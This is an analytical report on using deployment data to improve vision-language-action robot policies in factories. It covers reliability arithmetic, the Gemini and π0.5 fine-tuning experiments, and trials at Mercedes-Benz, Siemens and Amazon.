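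Whether a return of 274 is good depends on how hard the situation was, so the software searches the other recordings for moments when the camera image looked similar. It takes at most one moment from each recording, so that a single recording can't fill the list with near-identical frames, and calculates the return of the chunk that began there. Suppose it finds ten chunks, with returns of 150, 190, 205, 221, 230, 238, 246, 259, 281 and 290. The original chunk gets a positive label if its return is above the group's 70th percentile, which puts it in roughly the top 30%. That threshold is about 250 here, so 274 gets a positive label. If the bottle had tipped over and the scores had been 60, 62, 20, 0 and 0, the return would have been 132 and the label negative.

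The finished training example contains the images and joint readings, the instruction with the word "positive" attached, and the actions. A failed attempt can contain positive chunks, for example if the robot grasped the bottle correctly before dropping it, and a successful attempt can contain negative ones.

The short window is the method's most obvious weakness for factory work. A slightly bad grip may look fine for 1.8 seconds and cause a failure five seconds later, and a connector that is not fully seated may fail only at the end-of-line test. The value network used by Amin and colleagues predicts the eventual outcome, so it could in principle penalise the bad grip. Chen and colleagues object that it mostly measures time to success and overlooks rough handling. A factory would want to judge both how soon the robot succeeds and how roughly it handles the parts.

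### What happened on the robot

For each task, a person wearing a virtual reality headset recorded two hours of demonstrations, and the fine-tuning service trained a first policy on them. The robot then made 100 attempts. The researchers labelled the chunks and submitted them for training together with the demonstrations, which always counted as positive. They did this twice. Each time, the service started again from the base model instead of the latest specialist, so that errors from one round could not accumulate in the weights. Amin and colleagues restart from their base model for the same reason.

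The Gemini model improved in both cycles on all three tasks. The table shows its success rates before and after the two cycles, alongside those of π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model with public weights. π0.5 went through the same procedure with the same demonstrations.

| Task | Gemini, demonstrations only | Gemini, after two cycles | π0.5, demonstrations only | π0.5, after two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
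| Packing an object in a box | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
| Putting a bottle into a cup carrier | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| Passing a plate from hand to hand | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

The gains on the two harder tasks are large for so little data. The Gemini policy also did things no demonstration showed, such as turning the box before grasping it and retrying after a failed insertion. When π0.5 lost its grip, it often carried on with an empty hand.

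The π0.5 figures need some caution because the paper contradicts them elsewhere, giving 46% for both the bottle and the plate. The researchers also altered π0.5's network to take the label directly, and this version reached 48% with the bottle and 40% with the plate. All of these figures are far below Gemini's. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to Gemini's broader pretraining, although the two models also differ in design and size.

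A second comparison tested whether the labels were worth the effort. The researchers added only the 30% of attempts with the highest total scores and discarded the rest, a method called filtered imitation. Results were similar for the box and the bottle, but success with the plate reached only about 84%, compared with 96% for the labelled version. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference specifically to learning from failures.

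The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The first plate policy succeeded in 53 of its 100 attempts, so keeping only 30 attempts discarded at least 23 successes along with the failures. Part of the 12-point difference may therefore come from the labelled version having more data. A fairer test would compare it with a version that keeps every success.

The final success rates also come from starting layouts the policy had trained on. The researchers used each cycle's 100 attempts to measure one policy and train the next, and kept the same layouts throughout. The plate had only five layouts, so by the end the policy had trained on about 40 recorded attempts from each. The final 100 attempts were new runs from the same layouts, and were too few to tell a 1% failure rate from 0.1%. The phone-packing team's test was stricter in one respect, because it used two robots that had supplied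 no training data.

The experiment took place in a laboratory, where a person could reset the scene, and placing a bottle in a cup carrier probably tolerates more error than fitting a connector into a housing. Chen and colleagues also note that practice on a real robot is costly and carries safety risks, which would be greater beside a running production line. The experiment produced specialists for three tasks and left the base model unchanged. It is therefore good evidence that a customer could run the specialist loop on a Gemini model, but it doesn't test whether recordings from one factory would improve the model for everyone else.

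## How reliable must a factory robot be, and how would more data get it there?

A robot that completes one cycle a minute probably has to get more than 99% of its cycles right, and about 99.9% if a person has to step in after every failure. Recordings of failures help because they show what the next version has to learn. But failures become rarer as the robot improves, so learning from them slows as the robot nears the success rate that a factory needs. A large fleet is the best solution because it records more failures, as long as training can fix them.

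### What plants measure

Researchers usually report the share of attempts that succeed. A plant manager also cares about time and how often somebody has to walk over to the robot.

- Success per cycle is the share of cycles that end with the job done correctly. A cycle is one repetition of the station's job, and it may include several tries at the same grasp.
- Cycle time is how long each repetition takes.
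- Interventions per shift are the times a person has to pause, reset or help the robot.
- Mean time between failures (MTBF) is running time divided by the number of failures. SEMI's *Specification for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability*, a standard from the chip industry, also defines mean cycles between failures, which makes it easier to compare stations that run at different speeds. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, adds mean time between assists, which also captures short stops that an operator can clear.
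- Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) combines several losses in one number. ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2014) includes it among the standard measures for manufacturing, and the software vendor Fabrico lists its three factors as availability, performance and quality.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to calculate an OEE. The robot inserted and soldered three cables on each of 108 electric motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes on a live production line. A conventional program runs the station and calls on small learned controllers for the difficult steps, so the system isn't a VLA.

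The robot paused or slowed down when people came near, so it worked at full speed about 92% of the time (availability). Not counting those interruptions, each motor took 159 seconds. An experienced worker takes 141 seconds, so the robot worked at 89% of a person's speed (performance). Two of the 324 cable operations failed. If they were on different motors, 98% of the motors came out right (quality). Multiplying the three gives an OEE of about 80%. Failures caused the smallest of the three losses, so a plant might gain more from a faster robot than from a more accurate one.

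### What real stations require

One of the clearest published requirements comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where humanoids from the American company Figure loaded sheet metal for welding. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, each cycle had to take 84 seconds. The robot had to place all three parts correctly, to within 5 millimetres, in more than 99% of the cycles in a shift. The goal was zero interventions per shift.

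Each cycle has three parts, so getting 99% of cycles right means getting 99.7% of parts right. A ten-hour shift has about 429 cycles. A robot that only just reached 99% would get about four of them wrong, and it could meet the intervention goal only if it or the equipment around it dealt with all four.

Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) noted that Figure had not said how well the robots met the targets. Torka, in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany for the first time*, gave BMW's totals of more than 90,000 parts and about 1,250 operating hours, but no success rate. At three parts a cycle, those totals average one cycle every 150 seconds, much slower than 84 seconds, though the hours may include waiting for the welder or for new racks of parts.

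Other figures come from companies promoting their own robots. Xiaomi's humanoid had a cycle time of 76 seconds at one of the company's car assembly stations, where Xiaomi says human workers succeed about 99% of the time, Christa reported in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*. Nomagic, which sells warehouse robots, argues for a 99.9% success rate, because a robot that makes 600 picks an hour and fails 5% of the time needs someone to deal with its failures 30 times an hour. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company, plugged wires into parts on a moving conveyor with at least 99.5% success and a cycle time of 2.54 seconds, which met a car supplier's production benchmark, according to The Robot Report's *Sanctuary AI validates physical AI performance at Tier 1 automotive supplier* (2026).

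| Job | Cycle time | Success rate | Failures an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading sheet metal at BMW | 84 seconds | 99% (target) | 0.4 |
| Car assembly at Xiaomi | 76 seconds | 99% (human workers) | 0.5 |
| Warehouse picking | 6 seconds | 99.9% (Nomagic's target) | 0.6 |
| Plugging in wires | 2.54 seconds | 99.5% (Sanctuary AI's result) | 7.1 |

The first three rows all come to roughly one failure every two hours, although their success rates differ. The three numbers are of different kinds and could agree by chance, but a limit on failures per hour makes sense because a failure mostly takes up somebody's time. Wire plugging is an exception, possibly because a missed wire can continue down the conveyor to a person without stopping anything. At one cycle a minute, one failure every two hours is a success rate of 99.2%.

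Robots already meet this kind of standard in simpler work. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) concluded from interviews with roboticists that deployed warehouse-picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

### How often conventional robots stop

The arm of a conventional robot rarely breaks. KUKA's *Sustainably cost-efficient* (2021) gives a mean time between failures of 400,000 hours, or about 46 years, for the arms in one of its product lines. This means that a plant with 1,000 such arms should expect one to fail about every 400 hours, not that a single arm lasts 46 years.

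The cell around the arm stops far more often. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) cites research on more than 400 factories in which the average cell ran for 87 minutes between failures and was down 12% of the time. About 80% of the stops had causes unrelated to the robot, such as conveyors and faulty sensors. The figures are second-hand, and Sickler's company sells robot-monitoring software, so it benefits if people think cells stop often.

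If these figures are roughly right, an ordinary cell stops about five times in an eight-hour shift, and plants tolerate this. A learned policy that fails in 1% of cycles, at one cycle a minute, would add about five more stops per shift. The stoppage rate is a better comparison for a VLA than the 400,000 hours, which measure whether the gears and motors work, not whether the part ends up in the right place.

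### Failures per shift

A station that runs one cycle a minute completes 480 cycles in an eight-hour shift.

| Success per cycle | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Chance of a shift with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 19 | 25 minutes | Almost none |
| 99% | 4.8 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 62% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 167 hours | 95% |

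A goal of zero interventions per shift is therefore very hard to meet for a robot that can't recover by itself. Even with a 99.9% success rate, it would miss the goal in more than a third of shifts.

Failures are more disruptive when stations are in a row. If a line has 20 stations and no room to store parts between them, a failure at any station soon stops the whole line. If each station succeeds 99% of the time, about 18% of products would cause a stop. At 99.9%, about 2% would.

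### What recovery is worth

A failure wastes much less time if the robot can fix it without help. Suppose a person needs five minutes to reach the station, clear the part and restart the robot, while the robot needs 20 seconds to try again. Both times are invented, but five minutes is modest compared with Sickler's figures, which show that a quarter of the stops that weren't the robot's fault took more than 12 minutes to fix.

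| Success at the first try | Failures the robot fixes itself | Calls for help per shift | Extra time to finish 480 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | None | 19 | 96 minutes |
| 96% | 90% | 1.9 | 15 minutes |
| 99% | None | 4.8 | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | 0.5 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | None | 0.5 | 2.4 minutes |

A robot that succeeds 96% of the time and usually recovers from its failures is more useful here than one that succeeds 99% of the time and never recovers. Learning to recover from nine in ten failures reduces calls for help as much as cutting first-try failures to a tenth. Recovery may also be easier to learn than first-try reliability, since the Gemini policy in the CLIFT experiment began retrying failed insertions without any demonstrations of retrying.

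The motor line shows how recovery can work. A force sensor under the motor detects when a cable is stuck, which is hard to see in the camera images. The robot then pulls the cable back by a random distance between 2.5 and 4 millimetres and tries again. The randomness probably helps, because repeating the same movement would tend to cause the same jam.

A robot has to detect a failure before it can recover from it. Both failures Kim and colleagues recorded happened because the software registered a cable as inserted before it was fully in, so the robot moved on and the cable came loose. More examples of cables that are almost in might fix this, but more practice at inserting cables wouldn't necessarily.

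Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, found this side of reliability underdeveloped. They assessed 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including fault detection, fallback behaviour and a usable signal of the model's confidence. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. However, the team had GPT-5.1 judge each model from its paper and count anything unclear as missing, so some models may meet more criteria than their papers show.

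### What a test can prove

A run without failures proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean cycles in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 cycles without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%, or about 14 failures a shift. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cycles without a failure, or just over six shifts at one station. In *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, a blog post about Gemini Robotics 2.5, O’Shei (2026) similarly argues that plants need thousands of consecutive cycles on one station more than they need a long list of skills.

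The rule also applies to the unbroken runs that The Robot Report listed for Generalist AI's GEN-1. Folding 86 T-shirts in a row is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.5%, and servicing 200 robot vacuums with a rate of up to 1.5%. Only the run of 1,800 packed blocks has a limit close to 0.1%, at 0.17%. These limits hold only if the company reported typical runs rather than its longest ones.

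With two failures, the limit rises to about 6.3/n, so the two failures in 324 operations on the motor line are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 1.9%, about three times the observed rate. The same calculation isn't possible for Apollo 2's 96% at Mercedes-Benz because the number of attempts is unknown.

The test also has to resemble production. *Habilis-β* (2026), a report from the company Tommoro Robotics, describes models that did well in single trials but deteriorated quickly when they repeated a task, because small errors changed the starting position for the next cycle. The report therefore measures tasks completed per hour and the mean time between interventions over a continuous run. In an hour of real logistics work, the company's humanoid completed 124 tasks and needed help about 26 times. The π0.5 model completed 19 and needed help about 78 times. Tommoro Robotics trained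 its model on recordings of many cycles in a row, without resets, which is the kind of recording a working factory robot produces automatically.

Retraining makes reliability harder to demonstrate because each new version of the policy needs its own failure record. A station working one shift, five days a week, completes 2,400 cycles a week. If engineers installed a new policy there every week, no version would run long enough to show that its failure rate was below 0.1%.

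Showing that a new version is better than the old one takes even longer. For two versions with failure rates f₁ and f₂, the number of cycles each needs is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)².

Detecting an improvement from 4% to 2% takes about 1,100 cycles per version, or two to three shifts. Detecting one from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500 cycles per version, or 49 shifts. These counts give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Without a fleet, engineers trying to improve on 0.2% would mostly be guessing whether their last update helped.

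### Why the last failures take longest to collect

Suppose engineers want 100 failures before they train the next version. The number of cycles they need is 100 divided by the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Cycles for 100 failures | Shifts on one station | Shifts on 100 stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,500 | 5.2 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 21 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 208 | 2.1 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 2,083 | 21 |

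At a failure rate of 4%, one station produces 100 failures in about a week. A fleet would be faster, but the engineers probably couldn't label the failures and retrain the model in much less than a week. At 0.1%, one station working a single shift needs most of a year to produce 100 failures, while 100 stations need two days. This time saving is the strongest argument for a large installed base, and it applies late in a robot's development, after a pilot has dealt with the common failures.

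The delay adds up over several rounds. If every 100 failures let engineers halve the failure rate, getting from 4% to just below 0.1% would take six rounds and 157,500 cycles. One station would need 328 shifts to record those cycles, with more than half of the shifts in the last round. A hundred stations would need just over three shifts.

It is optimistic to assume that the failure rate halves every time. Early on, 100 failures might include 60 of the same kind, and one fix could remove all 60. Later, 100 failures might be spread over 50 kinds, with two examples of each. Nomagic describes reaching 99.9% as spending three years on a single boring failure mode.

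The 100 stations also have to do much the same job. If each does a different one, the model gets only one station's worth of failures per job, unless it can apply what it learns from one job to another. By this measure, 100 identical connector stations would be more useful to a data loop than several thousand unrelated systems, so Agile Robots' total of 20,000 systems is a poor guide to how fast its loop could run.

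### Which failures can training fix?

A failure is useful for training only if someone or something detects it, the factory lets the recording leave the site, and a better policy could have avoided it. As a made-up example, if the station detects 80% of its failures, customers share 70% of those, and a better policy could have avoided half of the shared ones, 100 failures yield 28 useful recordings. The fleet would then need about three and a half times the number of cycles in the table. The real percentages probably vary a lot between stations.

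The last condition matters most because it sets a floor on the failure rate. If worn grippers and badly placed cameras cause failures in 0.3% of cycles, and the policy can't work around them, no amount of training data will bring the rate down to 0.1%. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at a Siemens factory in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*. A large share of the failures there came from cameras with a poor view of the objects, and a network can't learn to respond to something that isn't in its images. The team had already made ordinary engineering changes, adding lighting, fixtures to hold the box and bin in place, and custom fingertips for the gripper.

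Training might reduce some faults that look mechanical. In Sickler's figures, 45% of the stops caused by the robot itself were position problems, for example after something bumped the equipment. A VLA might be able to adjust to these, but they are only about 9% of all stops in a cell. Conveyors, sensors and other equipment cause 80% of stops, and most of those would remain however good the policy became.

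Recordings can still help with hardware faults, because engineers can see which pad slipped or which cable broke. At BMW, the forearm of Figure's robot, which packs three joints into a small, hot space, failed more often than any other part. In response, Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot, removing a circuit board and the moving cables.

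## What have similar loops achieved in factories and warehouses?

Warehouse companies have used production data to improve picking robots for years, and robots in controlled tests have learned from their own attempts. But no published factory trial has yet shown a VLA reaching production reliability because of recordings from the site. The Mercedes-Benz trial had the best result, but it was reported without details of where the training data was recorded. The best-documented trial, at Siemens, fell short of what its engineers wanted.

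### Where Gemini Robotics stood in July 2026

Gemini Robotics 2 performed much better with simple grippers than with humanlike hands. In *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde*, Lellouche (2026) highlighted two of its weaker scores, 45.7% for picking an object off the floor and 44% for tying a rubbish bag. DeepMind's other scores ranged from 32% to about 90%.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
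|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, five-fingered hands | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
| | Sorting varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Precise insertion | 89.6% |

Precise insertion oddly scored higher than general picking and placing, perhaps because the insertion tests used a few familiar parts while the general tests used many unfamiliar objects. Either way, the scores are a reason to start with Agile Robots' Franka arms rather than its humanoid. But even an 89.6% success rate would mean about 50 failures in an eight-hour shift at one cycle a minute.

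In July, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal. Rao added that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A data loop partly works around this weakness by using a fleet of robots to collect hundreds of examples of a mistake, such as a dropped bracket.

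### What improved in version 2.5

DeepMind's November tests of Gemini Robotics 2.5 show large gains on some tasks. 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives seven before-and-after scores.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
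| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These examples cast doubt on the earlier reading of DeepMind's headline figure, an increase in success rates of between 30% and 100%. 凤凰网 calls the increase relative, but going from 29% to 75% is a relative gain of about 159%, and a relative gain from zero is infinite. If the headline figure is relative, all seven examples exceed that range and must be among the most improved of the 200 or so tasks. They would all fit the range if DeepMind meant percentage points, since their gains run from 40 to 95 points.

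The baseline is unclear too. Version 2 scored 32% with a dustpan in July, yet the earlier model in the November comparison scored zero. The November task may have been harder, or DeepMind may have compared version 2.5 with a model other than version 2.

The new version also worked 20% to 30% faster. Some of its other gains came from a guidance step DeepMind added, not from learning from more recordings. The step adjusts the robot's movements while it works to keep it away from hazards. With it, safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Version 2.5 also had the virtual practice spaces described earlier. An improvement between versions is therefore weak evidence for a factory data loop, even if DeepMind used some factory recordings.

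### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested version 2.5 on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). As described earlier, the job was sorting metal brackets into containers, known as kitting. Gemini's embodied reasoning model tracked the work while the VLA controlled the Apollo 2's arms and hands.

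The 96% success rate therefore reflects two models working together. The VLA might drop a bracket, which is easy to notice. The reasoning model might instead select the wrong bracket, which the VLA might then place perfectly. That mistake could be more expensive because nobody may notice it until a worker tries to fit the bracket to a car. The companies haven't said how many failures were of each kind, or whether a correctly placed wrong part counted as a failure.

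What they counted as one attempt also matters. Suppose a container holds ten brackets. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time, it fills only about 66% of containers without a mistake (0.96¹⁰). If 96% is instead the share of containers it fills without a mistake, it places about 99.6% of brackets correctly. The first robot would need constant supervision, while the second would be close to BMW's target for loading sheet metal.

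Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* noted that Google also did not disclose how often people had to help the robots and published no comparison with human workers. The result is especially hard to interpret without the number of interventions, because a robot that succeeds 96% of the time by itself is much more useful than one that does so with a person freeing stuck brackets.

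The few weeks of additional training that Apptronik's Jeff Cardenas mentioned, and the small drop afterwards, suggest that most of the learning happened before the robots reached the line. Cardenas did not specify where the recordings for those weeks came from, so it is unclear whether the trial used a data loop.

One possible source is Apptronik's Robot Park in Austin, Texas. Abdullahi (2026), in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*, reported that Apptronik opened it to collect real-world data for training humanoids with DeepMind. "Real-world" here means that physical robots do the tasks instead of simulated ones, not that the robots do paid work for a customer. Robot Park is closer to Agile Robots' data farms than to the flywheel in the March announcement.

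If the bracket data did come from Robot Park, the trial supports preparing a robot thoroughly elsewhere before installing it. A loop could still help reduce the remaining 4% failure rate. To raise the success rate from 96% to 99%, the partners would have to eliminate three in every four failures, and to reach 99.9%, 39 in every 40.

### Ten hours of data at a Siemens factory

Siemens published a much fuller account of a less successful project at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* describes how a team adapted Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model to a single job. From a pile of transparent bags, each holding a manual and a connector cable, two robot arms had to take one, put it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box and press everything down so the box would close flat.

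The team first recorded about 900 teleoperated attempts at a mock-up of the station in a Siemens laboratory, and found that it had to change the procedure. A human worker shakes the bag to settle its contents, then curls it to fit the gap. The model had no memory of earlier moments, so it struggled with a repetitive movement like shaking. Both movements were also hard to demonstrate consistently by remote control. In the new procedure, one arm lifted the bag so that gravity settled the contents, and the other pushed anything that stuck out into the gap.

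The team then had about two weeks on the factory floor. It started with an easy version of the job and removed the simplifications in stages.

| Stage | Conditions | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Fewer bags, contents settled at one end, every bag easy to grasp | 693 |
| Second round | As before, but the robot had to move some bags before grasping them | 199 |
| Third round | Full pile of scrambled bags, as in production | 1,401 |
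| Between rounds | Recovering from failed grasps, double picks and bad placements | 242 |

The 2,535 recordings average 14 seconds each and total about ten hours. After every round, the team reviewed the new recordings by hand, removed the faulty ones (less than 5%) and fine-tuned π0.5 on everything collected so far. The policy had to succeed at least 70% of the time before the next round could begin.

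The report doesn't give the final success rates, which "did not meet expectations", but it gives enough information to estimate them. In the last two trials, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 scrambled bags, with one minute for each attempt. The report lists the share of failures that involved each type of mistake, such as 23% and 7.7%. With no more than 30 attempts in a trial, those percentages fit only 13 or 26 failures. If the robot made 30 attempts per trial, it succeeded either 57% or 13% of the time. The higher figure is more plausible for a policy that had passed the 70% test under easier conditions, but even that is far too low for production.

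Some failed attempts included more than one mistake.

| Mistake | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Some contents stayed on top of the product | 65% |
| The robot picked up several bags | 23% |
| The bag didn't go fully into the box | 15% |
| The robot grasped the bag badly or missed it | 15% |

An ordinary pick-and-place test could easily overlook the most common mistake, because the bag is in the box. It still counts as a failure because the next step is to close the lid. Sometimes the hook on the cable's plug caught on the manual and the robot couldn't push it down. Small parts were also hard to see under the manual.

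The Siemens project shows how quickly engineers can collect data on site, but it doesn't show how much the data helped. The task became harder with every round, so comparing success rates between rounds would be misleading. The team also didn't report results for a version trained without the recovery recordings.

An operator made the recovery recordings by deliberately steering the arms into a bad position and then demonstrating how to get out of it. The partnership, by contrast, envisages robots learning from their own failures. The team warns that the staged failures may not match those the policy gets into. It recommends letting the policy run and having a person take over when it goes wrong. This kind of correction produced most of the improvement in the fleet experiment.

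Two other recommendations would change the model's input. One is to use the second arm's wrist camera for an extra view of the bag, since poor camera views caused many of the failures. The other is to give the model a memory so that it could learn to shake the bag. Either change would make the existing recordings less useful, because they don't show the second arm holding its camera over the bag or a robot shaking the bag. A factory that settles its camera positions early will waste less data.

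Siemens' result is a useful correction to reports of robots reaching 99% after an hour of task data, because ten hours weren't enough in Erlangen. But the result is too limited to judge factory loops by, since two weeks is a short time and π0.5 also did much worse than the Gemini model in the CLIFT experiment.

### Robots that practise the job themselves

Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, the model from Amin and colleagues that learns through advantage conditioning, has produced better evidence for a loop. In one task, taken from a factory, a two-armed robot had to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a packaging box, label it and put it in a crate. The team ran two rounds of practice with several hundred attempts each. The robot worked unaided in some attempts, and a person corrected it in others.

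After the second round, the robot completed about twice as many boxes per hour as before. It folded and labelled the box within ten minutes in roughly 90% of attempts, but still had trouble placing the finished box. The throughput gain became clear only after the second round, so a partner that judged the loop after one round might have given up too early.

Most of that gain probably came from speed. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rises if the robot fails less often or works faster. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, the success rate would rise from 80% to 90%, which would add only 12.5% to throughput. To double throughput, the robot would also have to cut the time per attempt by about 44%. The extra speed would be useful to a plant, but a faster robot with the same failure rate also needs help more often per hour.

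The test that best isolates the effect of practice involved folding T-shirts, not factory work. Amin and colleagues counted a fold as successful only if the collar ended up facing upwards, which the starting policy often got wrong. They ran two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, and the success rate reached 97%. The robot's own attempts were the only new recordings, so the improvement must have come from them and the labels.

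*RL-100*, an academic project, reports an even higher success rate. Its robots learn each task in three stages.

1. The policy imitates human demonstrations.
2. It improves by reinforcement learning on stored recordings. The software accepts an update only if it estimates that the new policy will do better than the old one.
3. The robot practises on the real task to remove the failures that remain.

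The finished policies succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts across eight tasks, which included folding cloth, unscrewing a part and making orange juice. This doesn't prove 99.9% reliability on any one task. If the attempts were divided equally, each task had 125, and by the 3/n rule its true failure rate could be as high as 2.4% at 95% confidence. The policies are also specialists, so the result doesn't show that practice on one task would improve a base model.

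The juicing robot later served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. Its policy was finished before this deployment, so the result shows that skills acquired through practice can work in a new place, but it does not show that data from customers made the robot better. At five minutes a drink, a figure chosen for illustration, the robot would have made 84 drinks in seven hours. Making 84 drinks without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.6%.

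### Warehouse picking, the older example

Warehouses have had working data loops for longer, partly because their robots have less to learn. In a typical system, a camera looks into a bin, software proposes several places where a suction cup could grip an item, and a network estimates the chance that each grip will work. The robot then chooses

g\* = the grip g with the highest p(success | o, g),

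where o is the camera image. Conventional software plans the arm's movement, so the network only has to rank the grips.

This makes recordings of failures useful immediately. If the robot tries a grip and drops the parcel, the software saves the image, the grip and the label "failed", and the network learns to predict a lower chance of success for similar grips. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action. A vacuum sensor or a barcode scan can usually show whether the pick worked. New kinds of item keep arriving, so the recordings don't become as repetitive as those from a connector station.

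One weakness of this method is that the robot records the outcome only for the grip it chose. If the network wrongly gives good grips on padded envelopes a low score, the robot will rarely try them and so rarely collect the data that would correct the mistake. Engineers can deal with this by having the robot occasionally try a lower-scoring grip, though this causes a few extra failures.

Amazon has published one of the clearest results. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour et al., 2023) describes a model that ranks grips for the company's fleet of Robin arms, which lift parcels out of piles. Amazon trained it on about 394,000 picks from production, and it performed better than hand-written rules. The fleet handled up to 5 million parcels a day, and more than 200 million during the evaluation.

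The training set of 394,000 picks was small for a fleet that size. At 5 million parcels a day, the robots would make that many picks in about two hours. The fleet's main benefit in this case was giving engineers a varied sample of real parcels, and then enough picks to measure even a tiny improvement, rather than a large volume of training data. However, a VLA has far more to learn than a ranking model, so two hours of a fleet's picks might not teach it much.

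Covariant, a San Francisco Bay Area company, tried to use warehouse data to build something closer to a base model. Its robots had been picking goods at customers' sites for several years when the company announced RFM-1 in March 2024. The model had 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and learned from text, images, video, robot actions and sensor readings, including recordings from those robots. Much like the world models discussed earlier, it could generate a video predicting what would happen after a proposed pick. Five months later, Amazon hired Covariant's three founders and about a quarter of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models.

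That deal suggests Amazon valued Covariant's people and models, but it doesn't show how much of the value came from production data. Amazon already had far more parcels to learn from than Covariant did.

Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines, started with simulation. Its founders had worked on Dex-Net, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, that trained a network on millions of simulated grasps. The company could therefore install useful robots before it had much production data. In January 2025, it announced PRIME-1, a base model trained on about 20 million images from its machines in operation. Ambi Robotics uses the model for several jobs, including judging parcels' shape and choosing where to grip them.

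Agile Robots could plausibly follow the same order, starting with demonstrations and simulation and adding production data later. But Ambi Robotics changed its model's design as well as the data, so better performance from PRIME-1 wouldn't show what the data contributed. The same problem affects Covariant's RFM-1.

Warehouses may give DeepMind a second source of data from working robots. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO would pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them, which usually leaves the supplier in charge of maintenance and software. That would make it easier to collect recordings and install new models. It is unclear whether DeepMind would receive any of the data. If it did, Agile Robots'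 installed base could be a less distinctive source of data than it seemed in March.

### Did deployment data cause the improvement?

The projects with real sites and the projects with careful comparisons are mostly different ones.

| Project | Did recordings from the work train the model? | Evidence that they caused an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz trial | Undisclosed | None published |
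| Siemens packaging | Yes, but people controlled the robots | No fair comparison between rounds |
| π\*0.6 box assembly | Yes, including the robot's own attempts | Throughput doubled over two rounds |
| RL-100 | Yes in the tests, no in the mall | Practice removed remaining failures |
| Amazon parcel picking | Yes | Learned ranking beat hand-written rules |
| Covariant and Ambi Robotics | Yes | Model design and data changed together |

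Amazon's result is the best evidence from a working site, but it compares learning with no learning. The engineers might have gained as much from 394,000 picks in a test centre, if they could have gathered a realistic mix of parcels there. The box-assembly result involves a VLA and a job much closer to what Agile Robots wants to do. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the robot's own attempts from the effect of the human corrections, or show that an equal number of new demonstrations would have helped less.

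The partners could settle this by comparing three copies of one model. They would leave the first unchanged, train the second on extra demonstrations from a laboratory, and train the third on the same number of hours of factory data. All three would then take turns at the same stations while people recorded every intervention. The result would favour factory data only if the third copy outperformed the second, because outperforming the first would show only that more training helped.

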